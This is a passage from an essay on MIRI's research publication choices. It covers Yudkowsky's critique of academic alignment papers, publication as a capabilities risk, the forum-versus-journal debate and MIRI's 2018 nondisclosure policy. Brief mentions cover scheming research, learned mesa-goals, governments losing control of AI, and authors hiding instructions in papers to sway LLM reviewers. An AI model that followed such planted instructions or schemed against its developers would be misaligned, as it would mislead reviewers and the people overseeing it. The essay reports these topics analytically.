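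The argument assumes that a researcher who can foresee a result won't learn much from it. Information theory gives this some support. From an experiment that either works or doesn't, a researcher learns the most on average, one bit, if both outcomes seem equally likely beforehand. A researcher who is 95% sure that it will work learns only about 0.29 bits on average. But a paper usually reports much more than whether something worked, and a researcher can be sure of getting a publishable result without knowing what it will be.

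Yudkowsky made a few exceptions. He considered Christiano one of the few people trying to have foundational ideas, although he thought those ideas were all wrong. He thought Olah, who studies what goes on inside neural networks, was on a path to something important but would get "far too little done far too late". He also credited Armstrong's work on the shutdown problem and Taylor's quantilizers.

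A participant objected that Yudkowsky was underestimating small problems, because people solve big problems by solving many small ones. Yudkowsky answered that he would value small problems no less than the participant did if there were decades to work on them. He suspected they disagreed about how much time was left and how hard alignment was. He expected people to face an AI they couldn't understand or control after writing many papers about small problems "that never got past 'small problems'".

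That answer makes the argument depend much less on academic incentives than it first seems to. If alignment takes many decades and that much time is left, safe and publishable projects may be a good way to do it. AI's rapid progress since 2021 supports Yudkowsky's view of how much time is left, but people still disagree about how hard alignment is. His claim that the papers taught him nothing is also hard to check without a record of what he expected each of them to find. In the same chat, he said he had been unpleasantly surprised by how simple a system can be and still generalise. He learned that from capabilities research, which makes AI more powerful, and much of that research came from people who wanted to publish.

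In June 2022 Yudkowsky repeated the charge in "AGI Ruin", a widely read list of reasons to expect advanced AI to kill everyone. He added that the field of AI safety couldn't recognise real progress if it happened. If that's true, it's a problem for MIRI too, because outsiders couldn't tell whether MIRI was making progress.

### Why academics don't fix the system

In his 2017 book *Inadequate Equilibria*, Yudkowsky tried to explain why academics don't change the way journals work, even though plenty of them dislike it. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, in *Review of "Inadequate Equilibria," by Eliezer Yudkowsky*, called it "a little gem of a book" and praised its insights into how bureaucracies fail. According to Aaronson, the book is about when someone can reasonably act as if they know better than the leading experts.

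In 2008, Yudkowsky wrote a series of essays comparing the rules of science with individual judgement. He argued that scientists demand an experiment before they accept a theory because their rules have to work even for people who reason badly, and that someone who reasons well can sometimes reach the right answer sooner. His main example was the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, which he thought was clearly right although no experiment had distinguished it from its rivals. Many physicists still disagree. The problem with his advice is that people who reason badly can be just as confident in their conclusions as people who reason well.

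In the book, Yudkowsky turned from scientists' rules of evidence to their careers. His central example is intravenous nutrition for babies who can't digest food normally. For decades its fat came from soybean oil, and many of the babies suffered liver damage. In one trial with babies who already had such damage, 37% of those on soybean oil died or needed a liver transplant, compared with 9% of those on fish oil. The trial had only 91 babies, and Yudkowsky wanted to know why nobody had run a study large enough to settle the matter.

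Yudkowsky argues that replication is neglected partly because the people who would have to do it wouldn't benefit from it. Scientists give most of the credit to whoever discovers an effect and very little to whoever confirms it, and the most prestigious journals don't publish replications. University hiring committees care a lot about those journals because the strongest candidates publish there, and the strongest candidates publish there because the committees care. A committee that ignored prestige would hire less prestigious people, and a researcher who ignored it might not get hired. An editor who required two independent replications of every discovery would lose the best papers to other journals.

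Economists call this a Nash equilibrium, where nobody can do better by changing only their own behaviour. Everyone might prefer a different arrangement, but they would all have to switch at the same time. Yudkowsky imagined a world where some scientists suggest effects, two others test each important one without talking to each other, and the announcement honours the funders of all three. No one in the real system has the power to introduce that arrangement. But he mentioned a few cases where scientists had acted together. When a publisher raised a journal's price too far, the whole editorial board sometimes resigned and founded a new journal.

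Machine learning, the field that matters most here, has changed more than his account would suggest. *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, an article in Transformer, describes how even the field's most traditional researchers have largely given up on established journals and post preprints instead. Transformer is a publication about AI whose main funder is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy. Researchers escaped one bad equilibrium, but they may have entered another. The article quotes Adam Gleave, who founded the research organisation FAR.AI, as saying that people have usually seen a conference's big papers on Twitter already, so there is less reason to publish at the conference if a researcher's standing depends on "how many Twitter likes you get".

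Yudkowsky's theory explains how a bad rule can survive, but it would explain the survival of a good rule equally well. Showing that peer review does harm requires looking at its effects. He gave a similar warning in the book, that people who see the same vision wherever they look might as well be blind. One reader objected to a story of his in which a journal will probably reject a paper because its author doesn't have tenure at a prestigious university. The reader pointed out that reviewers at most venues aren't supposed to know who the author is.

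### Publication as a danger

In the 2021 chat, Yudkowsky also made a very different argument, about AI research as a whole. He described the time left before someone builds AGI (artificial general intelligence, or AI that can do roughly everything people can) as a common resource that AI researchers use up by publishing. Publishing brings them status and higher salaries, while everyone else shares the loss.

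The more of a result its discoverer releases, the more time it uses up. Yudkowsky ranked the options from least to most open: keep the result quiet inside the company, announce and demonstrate it, publish a paper describing how to get it, release the code, and release the trained model. Competitors learn from an announcement that the result is possible, and each further step saves them more work. Each step also brings the researcher more prestige.

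Yudkowsky thought companies would have to stop publishing well before AGI was obviously close, because by then they would have given away almost everything. Suppose a company builds a system that would be deadly with much more computing power, and needs two years to make it safe. If the company has published everything up to the last few months, a competitor can build the same system about three months later, and then others will. He said that even if the first three groups held back, the fourth wouldn't.

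Yudkowsky called it futile to ask researchers to act against their own interests. Instead, he wanted companies, DeepMind above all, to let people publish nothing and still get good salaries and promotions. He also wanted projects closed off from the rest of the company, because if 150 employees know an idea, he expected one of them to mention it to an outsider over a beer. He could have used such an arrangement himself, since he had a few machine learning ideas that he wanted to try only with people he trusted and without publishing the results.

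A participant replied that DeepMind and OpenAI already withheld some results. They have since become much more secretive, though mostly not for Yudkowsky's reasons. Transformer dates the change to around 2022, when the companies began to sell products and sped up their race with each other. A former OpenAI employee described policy, communications and legal staff searching papers for anything unflattering. Researchers avoided projects they didn't expect to pass this review, and it was much easier to publish claims about how good AI would be than about its downsides. This secrecy can suppress safety findings that Yudkowsky would presumably want people to see. It also hasn't stopped the race, although the race might have gone even faster if the companies had published everything.

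METR, which evaluates AI systems, reported in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic had removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers speed up. Yudkowsky gave a similar reason in 2021, but a company worried only about its competitors would also remove such evidence.

This argument is a little hard to reconcile with the earlier ones. If the wish to publish produces mostly worthless work on alignment, it is unclear why it produces dangerously useful work on capabilities. The most likely explanation is that anyone can quickly see whether a new method makes an AI more capable, so the papers that win prestige tend to describe methods that work. Nobody can yet run that kind of test on a method for aligning an AI smarter than people. Still, someone who thinks academic safety research is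 excellent can agree with Yudkowsky that AI companies should publish less, and someone who thinks most safety papers are worthless may see no danger in publishing them.

### The case for academic standards

Many alignment researchers outside universities published mainly on LessWrong and its more selective offshoot, the AI Alignment Forum. David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, argued against this in a 2023 LessWrong post. He had been telling these researchers to write up their work properly and send it to machine learning conferences. They replied that they were already working with everyone they wanted to talk to, didn't know how to write conference papers, and were too busy. Krueger thought they were losing the help of experts they had never met. He concluded that funders should make their money conditional on work that outsiders can follow.

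He also offered what he called a cynical thought, that not publishing is a good way to build a moat. Newcomers have to come and talk to the people who already know the work, and nobody more skilled makes it obsolete. One commenter found this implausible, since anyone can read a forum post for free and many journals charge. But a free post doesn't help a reader who can't follow it. Another commenter had shown forum posts to people in machine learning, and some of them couldn't even say the posts were wrong because they weren't sure what the posts meant. A third thought Yudkowsky's "grudge against academia" had set back alignment research well beyond MIRI.

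The best reply to Krueger came from a researcher who worked on both neuroscience and alignment. He estimated that, for some projects, the time needed to get a paper into a conference would cut the amount of other useful work by half or more. He reached neuroscientists by writing posts for them and emailing them about their papers. Sometimes an author told him that he might be the first person to read a paper in detail, apart from close collaborators and referees, which suggests that journals are not a good way to reach people.

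His critics answered that few people are so energetic. One argued that publication is a public good that mostly benefits other people, so researchers who consider only their own benefit will publish too little. The same critic warned that it's easy to mistake work for progress when a referee would quickly show that someone else had already done it. Another commenter gave the example of "semiotic physics", some LessWrong writers' name for their attempt to understand language models through the mathematics of complex systems. They discussed it as though nobody had thought of it before. Muehlhauser had found a similar fault in Yudkowsky's "volition" in 2011.

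Forums have incentives of their own. The economist Robin Hanson has noticed that amateur scholars often lose an early lead because they rely on informal conversation, personal connections and the consensus of a small group of fellow enthusiasts. When someone quoted this under Krueger's post, another commenter replied that Hanson's own blog posts had influenced far more people than his hundred or so academic publications. That may well be true, but Hanson worried that the amateurs' work wouldn't last. On the Alignment Forum, new members must first win "significant trust" from existing members, and working on alignment professionally isn't enough. An academic referee can also be biased, but is less likely to be the author's friend.

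Transformer found the same closeness offline. Many AI safety researchers live with, work with and date each other in a few cities, and a small circle of funders pays for much of their work. Specialists in language processing complain that newcomers from this community reinvent existing methods because they don't engage with mainstream venues. Critics of research on "scheming", in which an AI secretly works against its developers, compare it to the study of ape language some fifty years ago, when researchers badly wanted to find language in apes and read too much into the animals' behavior. The critics want stricter standards of evidence because they take the risk of scheming seriously.

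Peer review is a long-established way of finding such mistakes, and Transformer argues that it helps earn scientists public trust, along with their qualifications and years of training. It currently works rather badly in machine learning. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety organisation Apollo Research, said that even the fastest conferences take about three months, which at the frontier of AI is "like three years in the rest of the world". Reviewing is unpaid and tedious. So many reviewers hand it to ChatGPT that ICML, one of the biggest conferences, has publicly condemned the practice. ICML has also had to forbid authors from hiding instructions in their papers that tell the chatbot to review them favourably.

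These faults don't make forums better at finding errors, but they strengthen the case for a compromise that one of Krueger's supporters suggested. Researchers would write a proper paper, post it as a preprint and submit it to a journal for the referees' comments, then decide whether the revisions are worth their time. With this approach, a referee might have caught the gaps in *Asymptotic Convergence* sooner.

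## The 2018 decision to keep results private, and what MIRI has published since

MIRI decided to publish less at about the time outsiders were complaining that it published too little. The change began with new research directions, which MIRI (2017) described to donors in its year-end fundraiser. It was exploring them alongside agent foundations and wanted software engineers as well as mathematicians to work on them. It hoped to hire about ten researchers within two years and to raise its yearly budget from roughly $1.9 million to $3.5 million. It also warned that most of what it tried wouldn't work.

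Fallenstein, Yudkowsky and Soares came up with the ideas behind the new directions. Nearly all of today's AI learns by gradient descent, in which a computer repeatedly makes small changes to a huge set of numbers to improve the system's performance. This can produce a very capable system that nobody understands. MIRI wanted a different foundation that would be just as general but would let people see how a system reasons and aim it at a chosen task. Its engineers wrote much of their code in Haskell, a programming language with a strict mathematical style. Soares didn't expect the work to produce a system that could sort pictures of cats any time soon. Little else about the work is public, because MIRI announced in November 2018 that it wouldn't share the technical details.

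### "Nondisclosed-by-default"

Under the new policy, MIRI would keep most results private unless it explicitly decided to release them, usually because it expected a specific benefit for safety. This reversed the practice of most researchers, who publish a result unless they have a reason not to. Soares signed the announcement, though colleagues wrote parts of it. He said he was explaining how he thought about the decision, not offering an argument that should persuade any rational person in his position.

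MIRI was in a hurry, and explaining unfinished ideas to outsiders takes time. Soares also doubted that outsiders would get much out of them. The research aimed at what MIRI calls deconfusion, meaning clearer concepts rather than working methods, and he compared it to the early study of electricity and magnetism. Michael Faraday filled hundreds of pages with notes and diagrams, which James Clerk Maxwell later condensed into a few equations, and most scientists could safely wait for the equations. Soares kept meeting people who had read MIRI's papers and badly misunderstood the reasons for the work, so he concluded that outsiders would lose little if MIRI kept its results private.

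The comparison better supports publishing. Maxwell found the equations by reading Faraday, which he could do because Faraday had published his findings. MIRI was betting that its own staff would do both Faraday's part and Maxwell's. If readers misunderstand a paper, its author can write a clearer one.

Another reason was that researchers who expect to publish everything start to censor themselves. Soares reported that he and his colleagues shied away from ideas they hadn't yet checked for whether they might help someone build more powerful AI. Checking takes a lot of effort, so they were avoiding a large area that might contain most of the ideas they needed. Under the policy, they could share an idea with each other first and consider its dangers only if they wanted to publish it. Even before the policy, according to board member Anna Salamon, MIRI "tried paranoidly" to make sure logical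 induction wasn't dangerous before releasing it.

### Two ways a theory of alignment could turn out

MIRI worried about what might happen if its research succeeded, but didn't argue that its existing results were dangerous. Soares used two comparisons to explain why he couldn't tell what success would lead to.

Computers round numbers off, and the errors can build up. In interval arithmetic, a computer tracks a lower and an upper bound instead of a single number. For example, if a number lies between 3.9 and 4.1, the computer can report that its square root lies between 1.97 and 2.03. The bounds show the user how large the error can be, but the method will never speed up the calculations behind AI. If a theory of alignment turned out like that, MIRI should share it as widely as possible, because developers could use it to make AI safer without making it more powerful.

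Researchers relied heavily on probability theory when they developed machine learning, even though the theory can't recognise a cat by itself and a programmer can build software that does without thinking much about probability. If a theory of alignment turned out to be similarly useful, other people might use it years later to build more powerful systems, so it's much less clear that MIRI should publish it. Soares thought it was very hard to predict what an insight would lead to, so he favoured long delays before releasing anything.

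This also explains how Soares could consider the same ideas both nearly useless to others and possibly unsafe to share. They weren't useful yet, but someone might turn them into something dangerous after five or ten years. He accepted that there was less to fear if AGI was close, because ordinary deep learning would get there before anyone could exploit MIRI's ideas. But MIRI's staff disagreed about how close it was, and he didn't want a policy that was safe only if AGI came soon. Deep learning has since advanced so fast that publishing the work would probably have made little difference to capabilities, though Soares couldn't have known that in 2018.

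### The evidence from closed retreats

The only evidence that secrecy helped came from MIRI's own researchers. MIRI had held retreats and set aside rooms where everyone knew that nothing they said would be shared without a "lengthy and irritating bureaucratic process". Participants reported that they could think more freely and brainstorm more widely.

They were probably right about how it felt. But MIRI didn't count the good ideas that came out of these sessions, or compare the sessions with equally quiet ones that weren't secret. A retreat also differs from an ordinary week in the office in many other ways. Two years later, MIRI wrote that small research retreats seemed to produce unusually productive conversations, and attributed much of this to their novelty and fixed length. In 2020 its researchers had also found that they worked better living together in the countryside during the pandemic.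 So privacy may have helped, but the reports can't separate its effect from the other effects of a retreat. They also can't show whether the extra ideas were any good, which is harder to find out when fewer people see them.

### What MIRI expected to lose

Soares expected the policy to have substantial drawbacks. MIRI would find it harder to attract new researchers and to judge them by working with them. It would help researchers elsewhere less and get less criticism from them. Donors would have less information for judging its work. Keeping secrets would itself be a social and practical burden. He planned to make up for some of the damage to recruitment, wasn't very worried about slowing down other researchers, and expected MIRI to bear the other drawbacks in full. These drawbacks were why MIRI hadn't adopted the policy years earlier, when it was shorter of money and fewer other groups were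 doing outreach.

Axios' *Breaking with tradition, AI research group goes radio silent* (2018) described the policy as the most extreme reaction so far to the worry that open research could be dangerous. Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, was glad that someone had tried it, because other AI researchers could see the consequences.

Readers discussed the policy under Bensinger's *On MIRI's new research directions* (2018), a LessWrong post that linked to the announcement. It reminded Ben Pace of the mathematician Alexander Grothendieck, who worked alone for three years when he was young and believed this had freed him from the fashions of his field. Pace thought the policy was sensible for an organisation that only wanted to make research progress, but a very bad strategy for building a field. David Manheim was familiar with the mental walls from biosecurity, where people can't openly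 discuss how to prevent an attack in case they give someone the idea.

Donald Hobson pointed out that MIRI's future researchers might still be students learning the subject from its published work, and suggested that MIRI post rough notes once it was confident they were safe. Another commenter, who was planning a dissertation on closely related problems, said it would be frustrating to spend it rediscovering what MIRI already knew, although he thought the policy might still be worthwhile.

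A few readers tried to criticise the research itself, though they had only a few sentences describing it. John Maxwell thought MIRI was confusing itself by using "optimization" both for finding the highest value of a function and for an agent changing the world to suit its preferences. Charlie Steiner doubted that any new foundation could make AI simple to understand, since a system that recognises cats has to be complicated somehow. MIRI may have had good answers, but these were objections to the basic idea of the project, and the people who raised them had no way to follow them up.

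### Donors who couldn't see the work

Open Philanthropy, MIRI's largest funder, kept funding MIRI after the 2018 decision. Its *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support* (2019) reports a grant of $2,652,500 over two years, on top of the 2017 grant. Open Philanthropy saw the advantages and disadvantages much as before, and a committee set the amount by combining its members' judgements. Open Philanthropy mentioned no new expert reviews like those of 2016, and reviewers would have needed access to unpublished work to judge most of what the money was for. In 2020 it made a further grant of $7,703,750, about twice as much as in 2017.

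It's harder to tell how smaller donors reacted. The number of new donors fell by 27% in 2018, but MIRI announced the policy only in late November, and 2017 had been an unusually good year because of high cryptocurrency prices. MIRI was not short of money. It spent slightly over $7.4 million in 2020, about twice as much as in 2018, according to its *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020).

MIRI also kept recruiting. In 2018 it ran eight workshops for programmers and computer scientists, where staff could get to know people without relying on published papers. One participant joined full-time and four became interns. This was slow progress towards a target of ten new researchers, but by 2020 the team was larger than it has been in any year since.

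### What stayed public

The policy applied to most but not all of MIRI's research. In the same month, MIRI (2018) announced that all of "Embedded Agency" was online. This series of posts by Garrabrant and Abram Demski presents the agent foundations problems as parts of a single difficulty, which is that nobody knows how to describe good reasoning by an agent that is part of the world it reasons about. MIRI also released exercises for people who wanted to learn the mathematics.

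"Risks from Learned Optimization" (2019) is probably the best-known paper from these years. It is about AI that learns a goal of its own during training, which may not be the goal its designers were training it for. Similarly, evolution selected humans for passing on their genes, but humans ended up wanting things like ice cream and using birth control. Garrabrant was one of the five authors. MIRI described the others as one of its interns and three outside collaborators, so the paper came partly from the kind of outside cooperation that the policy made harder.

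Garrabrant had also predicted how much progress MIRI's public work would make in 2018 in each of five areas, on a scale where 1 meant limited progress and 3 meant modest progress. He expected a 2 or 3 in every area. The published results fell short of his prediction in three areas and matched it in two. The shortfall is weak evidence of how the research was going, because MIRI had kept more of it private than he expected. MIRI didn't make predictions for 2019 because it couldn't easily guess what it would disclose. This was a loss, since outsiders could no longer check its forecasts as they had in 2016.

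In 2020 MIRI called two new theories its most interesting public work. Garrabrant's "Cartesian frames" describe an agent and its surroundings without assuming a fixed boundary between them. "Infra-Bayesianism", by Kosoy and Alex Appel, is a theory of how to reason when the truth may not be among the possibilities the reasoner can consider. Both first appeared as posts on LessWrong and the Alignment Forum. But the *Journal of Applied Logics* published a revised version of Kosoy's paper on optimal predictors, which had divided Open Philanthropy's reviewers as a draft in 2016.

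### The private research fails

In the same 2020 update, Soares wrote that the private project he had been most excited about had "largely failed", partly because the work was going too slowly for the time he thought was left. He and Yudkowsky no longer had enough hope in it to make it their main work. He didn't know whether MIRI had carried it out badly, the problem was too hard, or the theory was wrong. Some staff left, some tried to rescue the project, and others moved on to different experiments. MIRI added that most of its other research was also private, and that its published work wasn't representative of the whole.

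In 2018 Soares expected the policy to speed up MIRI's research considerably. The project's failure doesn't prove him wrong, because it was a long shot and might have failed just as slowly in public. He didn't consider secrecy as an explanation for the failure. But if the theory was wrong, outside critics would have been the most likely to notice early, and few of them saw it.

Keeping results private had another drawback that MIRI hadn't listed in 2018. Other researchers can learn from a failed project if they can find out what went wrong. Soares himself was unsure why this one failed, and outsiders don't have the details they would need to work it out. Clark had hoped that the AI community would learn from MIRI's example, but it has learned mostly that the project didn't work.

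### From research to persuasion

In 2018 MIRI said it was leaving outreach to others so that it could concentrate on research. Within about five years it had reversed this. The *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024), MIRI's first since July 2022, gave its new priority as informing the public and changing policy. MIRI had become more pessimistic about anyone solving alignment in time, but somewhat more hopeful that governments would agree to halt development of the most advanced AI for a very long time. After ChatGPT came out, politicians and the public had taken its warnings more seriously than it had expected.

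Some readers asked why MIRI still made its case on LessWrong rather than in journals if it wanted to convince governments. One answer was that journals are too slow, but another reader pointed out that MIRI had held its main views for decades.

The agent foundations team, which had produced much of MIRI's public research, left at the end of June 2024. MIRI (2024) explained that Soares and Yudkowsky, who had sponsored the team, no longer expected this kind of work to produce significant results in time. Managers had considered changing the team's focus or letting it continue as a separate group with its own funding, but decided it was best to part ways. Demski (2024), in *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding*, wrote more bluntly that MIRI had "eliminated" the team. The process leading to the decision had taken up much of Demski's research time that year, and Demski had still not found funding more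 than a month later. MIRI called the team's work "stellar", so it seems to have closed the team because time was short rather than because the research was poor.

MIRI still does some technical alignment research. A former communications manager wrote in *Gretta Duleba's Shortform* (2026) that MIRI "never stopped", though the research is now a much smaller part of its work. MIRI makes little of it public. Among the papers on its blog, the newest entry that isn't about governance is a talk on "finite factored sets", Garrabrant's 2021 theory of how to infer from data which events come before others.

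### A bestseller and some workshop papers

In September 2025 Yudkowsky and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book for general readers. They argue that if anyone uses anything like current methods to build an AI far smarter than people, it will kill everyone. The book was a *New York Times* bestseller. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, the economist Ben Bernanke, the actor Whoopi Goldberg and the political strategist Steve Bannon endorsed it. Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien (2026) report in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer* that a member of Congress held up the book in the chamber in January 2026. The book cost MIRI far more than it earned, but MIRI had wanted it to raise the alarm rather than make money.

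A bestseller reaches many more people than a journal article, but no referee has to approve its argument. Critics examined this book's argument after publication. Clara Collier objected in *Asterisk Magazine* that Yudkowsky had formed his views when he expected AI to work quite differently, and that he had reached the same conclusions about deep learning. Duncan Sabien, a MIRI employee, answered that the argument had never depended on how people build the AI, and that deep learning made the danger worse because nobody understands the systems it produces. That is a reasonable defence of the general worry, but it gives less support to the book's much stronger claim that everyone will die, which depends on the goals and behaviour of such systems.

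MIRI's more academic writing now comes from its Technical Governance Team. In November 2025 the team released a draft international agreement that would limit how much computing developers can use to train AI and restrict some kinds of AI research. The reason for restricting research is similar to MIRI's reason for keeping its own results private in 2018, which was that they might help people build more powerful AI.

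The team had six papers at a workshop of ICML, a major machine learning conference, in July 2026. MIRI's *Summary: TGT's 2026 ICML Papers* (2026) lists their subjects, which include how governments could lose the ability to control AI if they wait too long, and whether developers could escape limits on computing by spreading training over many locations. In *Second Workshop on Technical AI Governance Research*, Soder and Wei justified the workshop by saying the field had no regular venue of its own. So MIRI is sending papers to a workshop in a field still forming, as it did with corrigibility in 2015.

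Most of MIRI's output is for other readers. *Announcing: AI StopWatch* (2026) introduced a daily news service and also mentioned public talks, seven translations of the book and a newspaper article calling for a halt to advanced AI. By early December 2026, the latest posts on MIRI's website were mainly memos and statements about policy.

### Whether the policy still applies

MIRI has apparently never announced an end to the 2018 policy. When it held its first fundraiser in six years (MIRI 2025), a reader on the Effective Altruism Forum complained that it was asking the public for money without showing what it had done with earlier donations. The reader suggested that MIRI at least give the cost and general nature of its secret projects and say whether they were still going. Sabien replied that MIRI had adopted "closed-by-default research years ago", but didn't say whether the policy still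 applied. He thought the reader was overestimating the role of secrecy, and said MIRI didn't publish full accounts of its projects mainly because it wanted the freedom to try strange things without justifying each one. He accepted that donors who wanted more certainty should give elsewhere.

Sabien also described a large research push that he thought had been the right bet but had "resulted in (essentially) nothing". He dated it to 2020 and 2021, so he may have meant a later attempt than the one Soares gave up on in 2020.

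MIRI doesn't seem to have released the technical work from the private project either. In 2022 it published an internal document that Yudkowsky wrote in 2017, but this was about strategy, specifically what a responsible project to build AGI would need. MIRI had held it back because nobody managed to rewrite it to the staff's satisfaction.

The case for keeping the technical work private is weaker now than it was in 2018. MIRI has given up on it as its main hope, and by Soares's reasoning, such ideas are less dangerous when deep learning is already close to AGI. MIRI may still consider some of the work unsafe, or writing up a failure may just be too much work. Either way, someone who wants to try an alternative to gradient descent today can't find out what MIRI tried.
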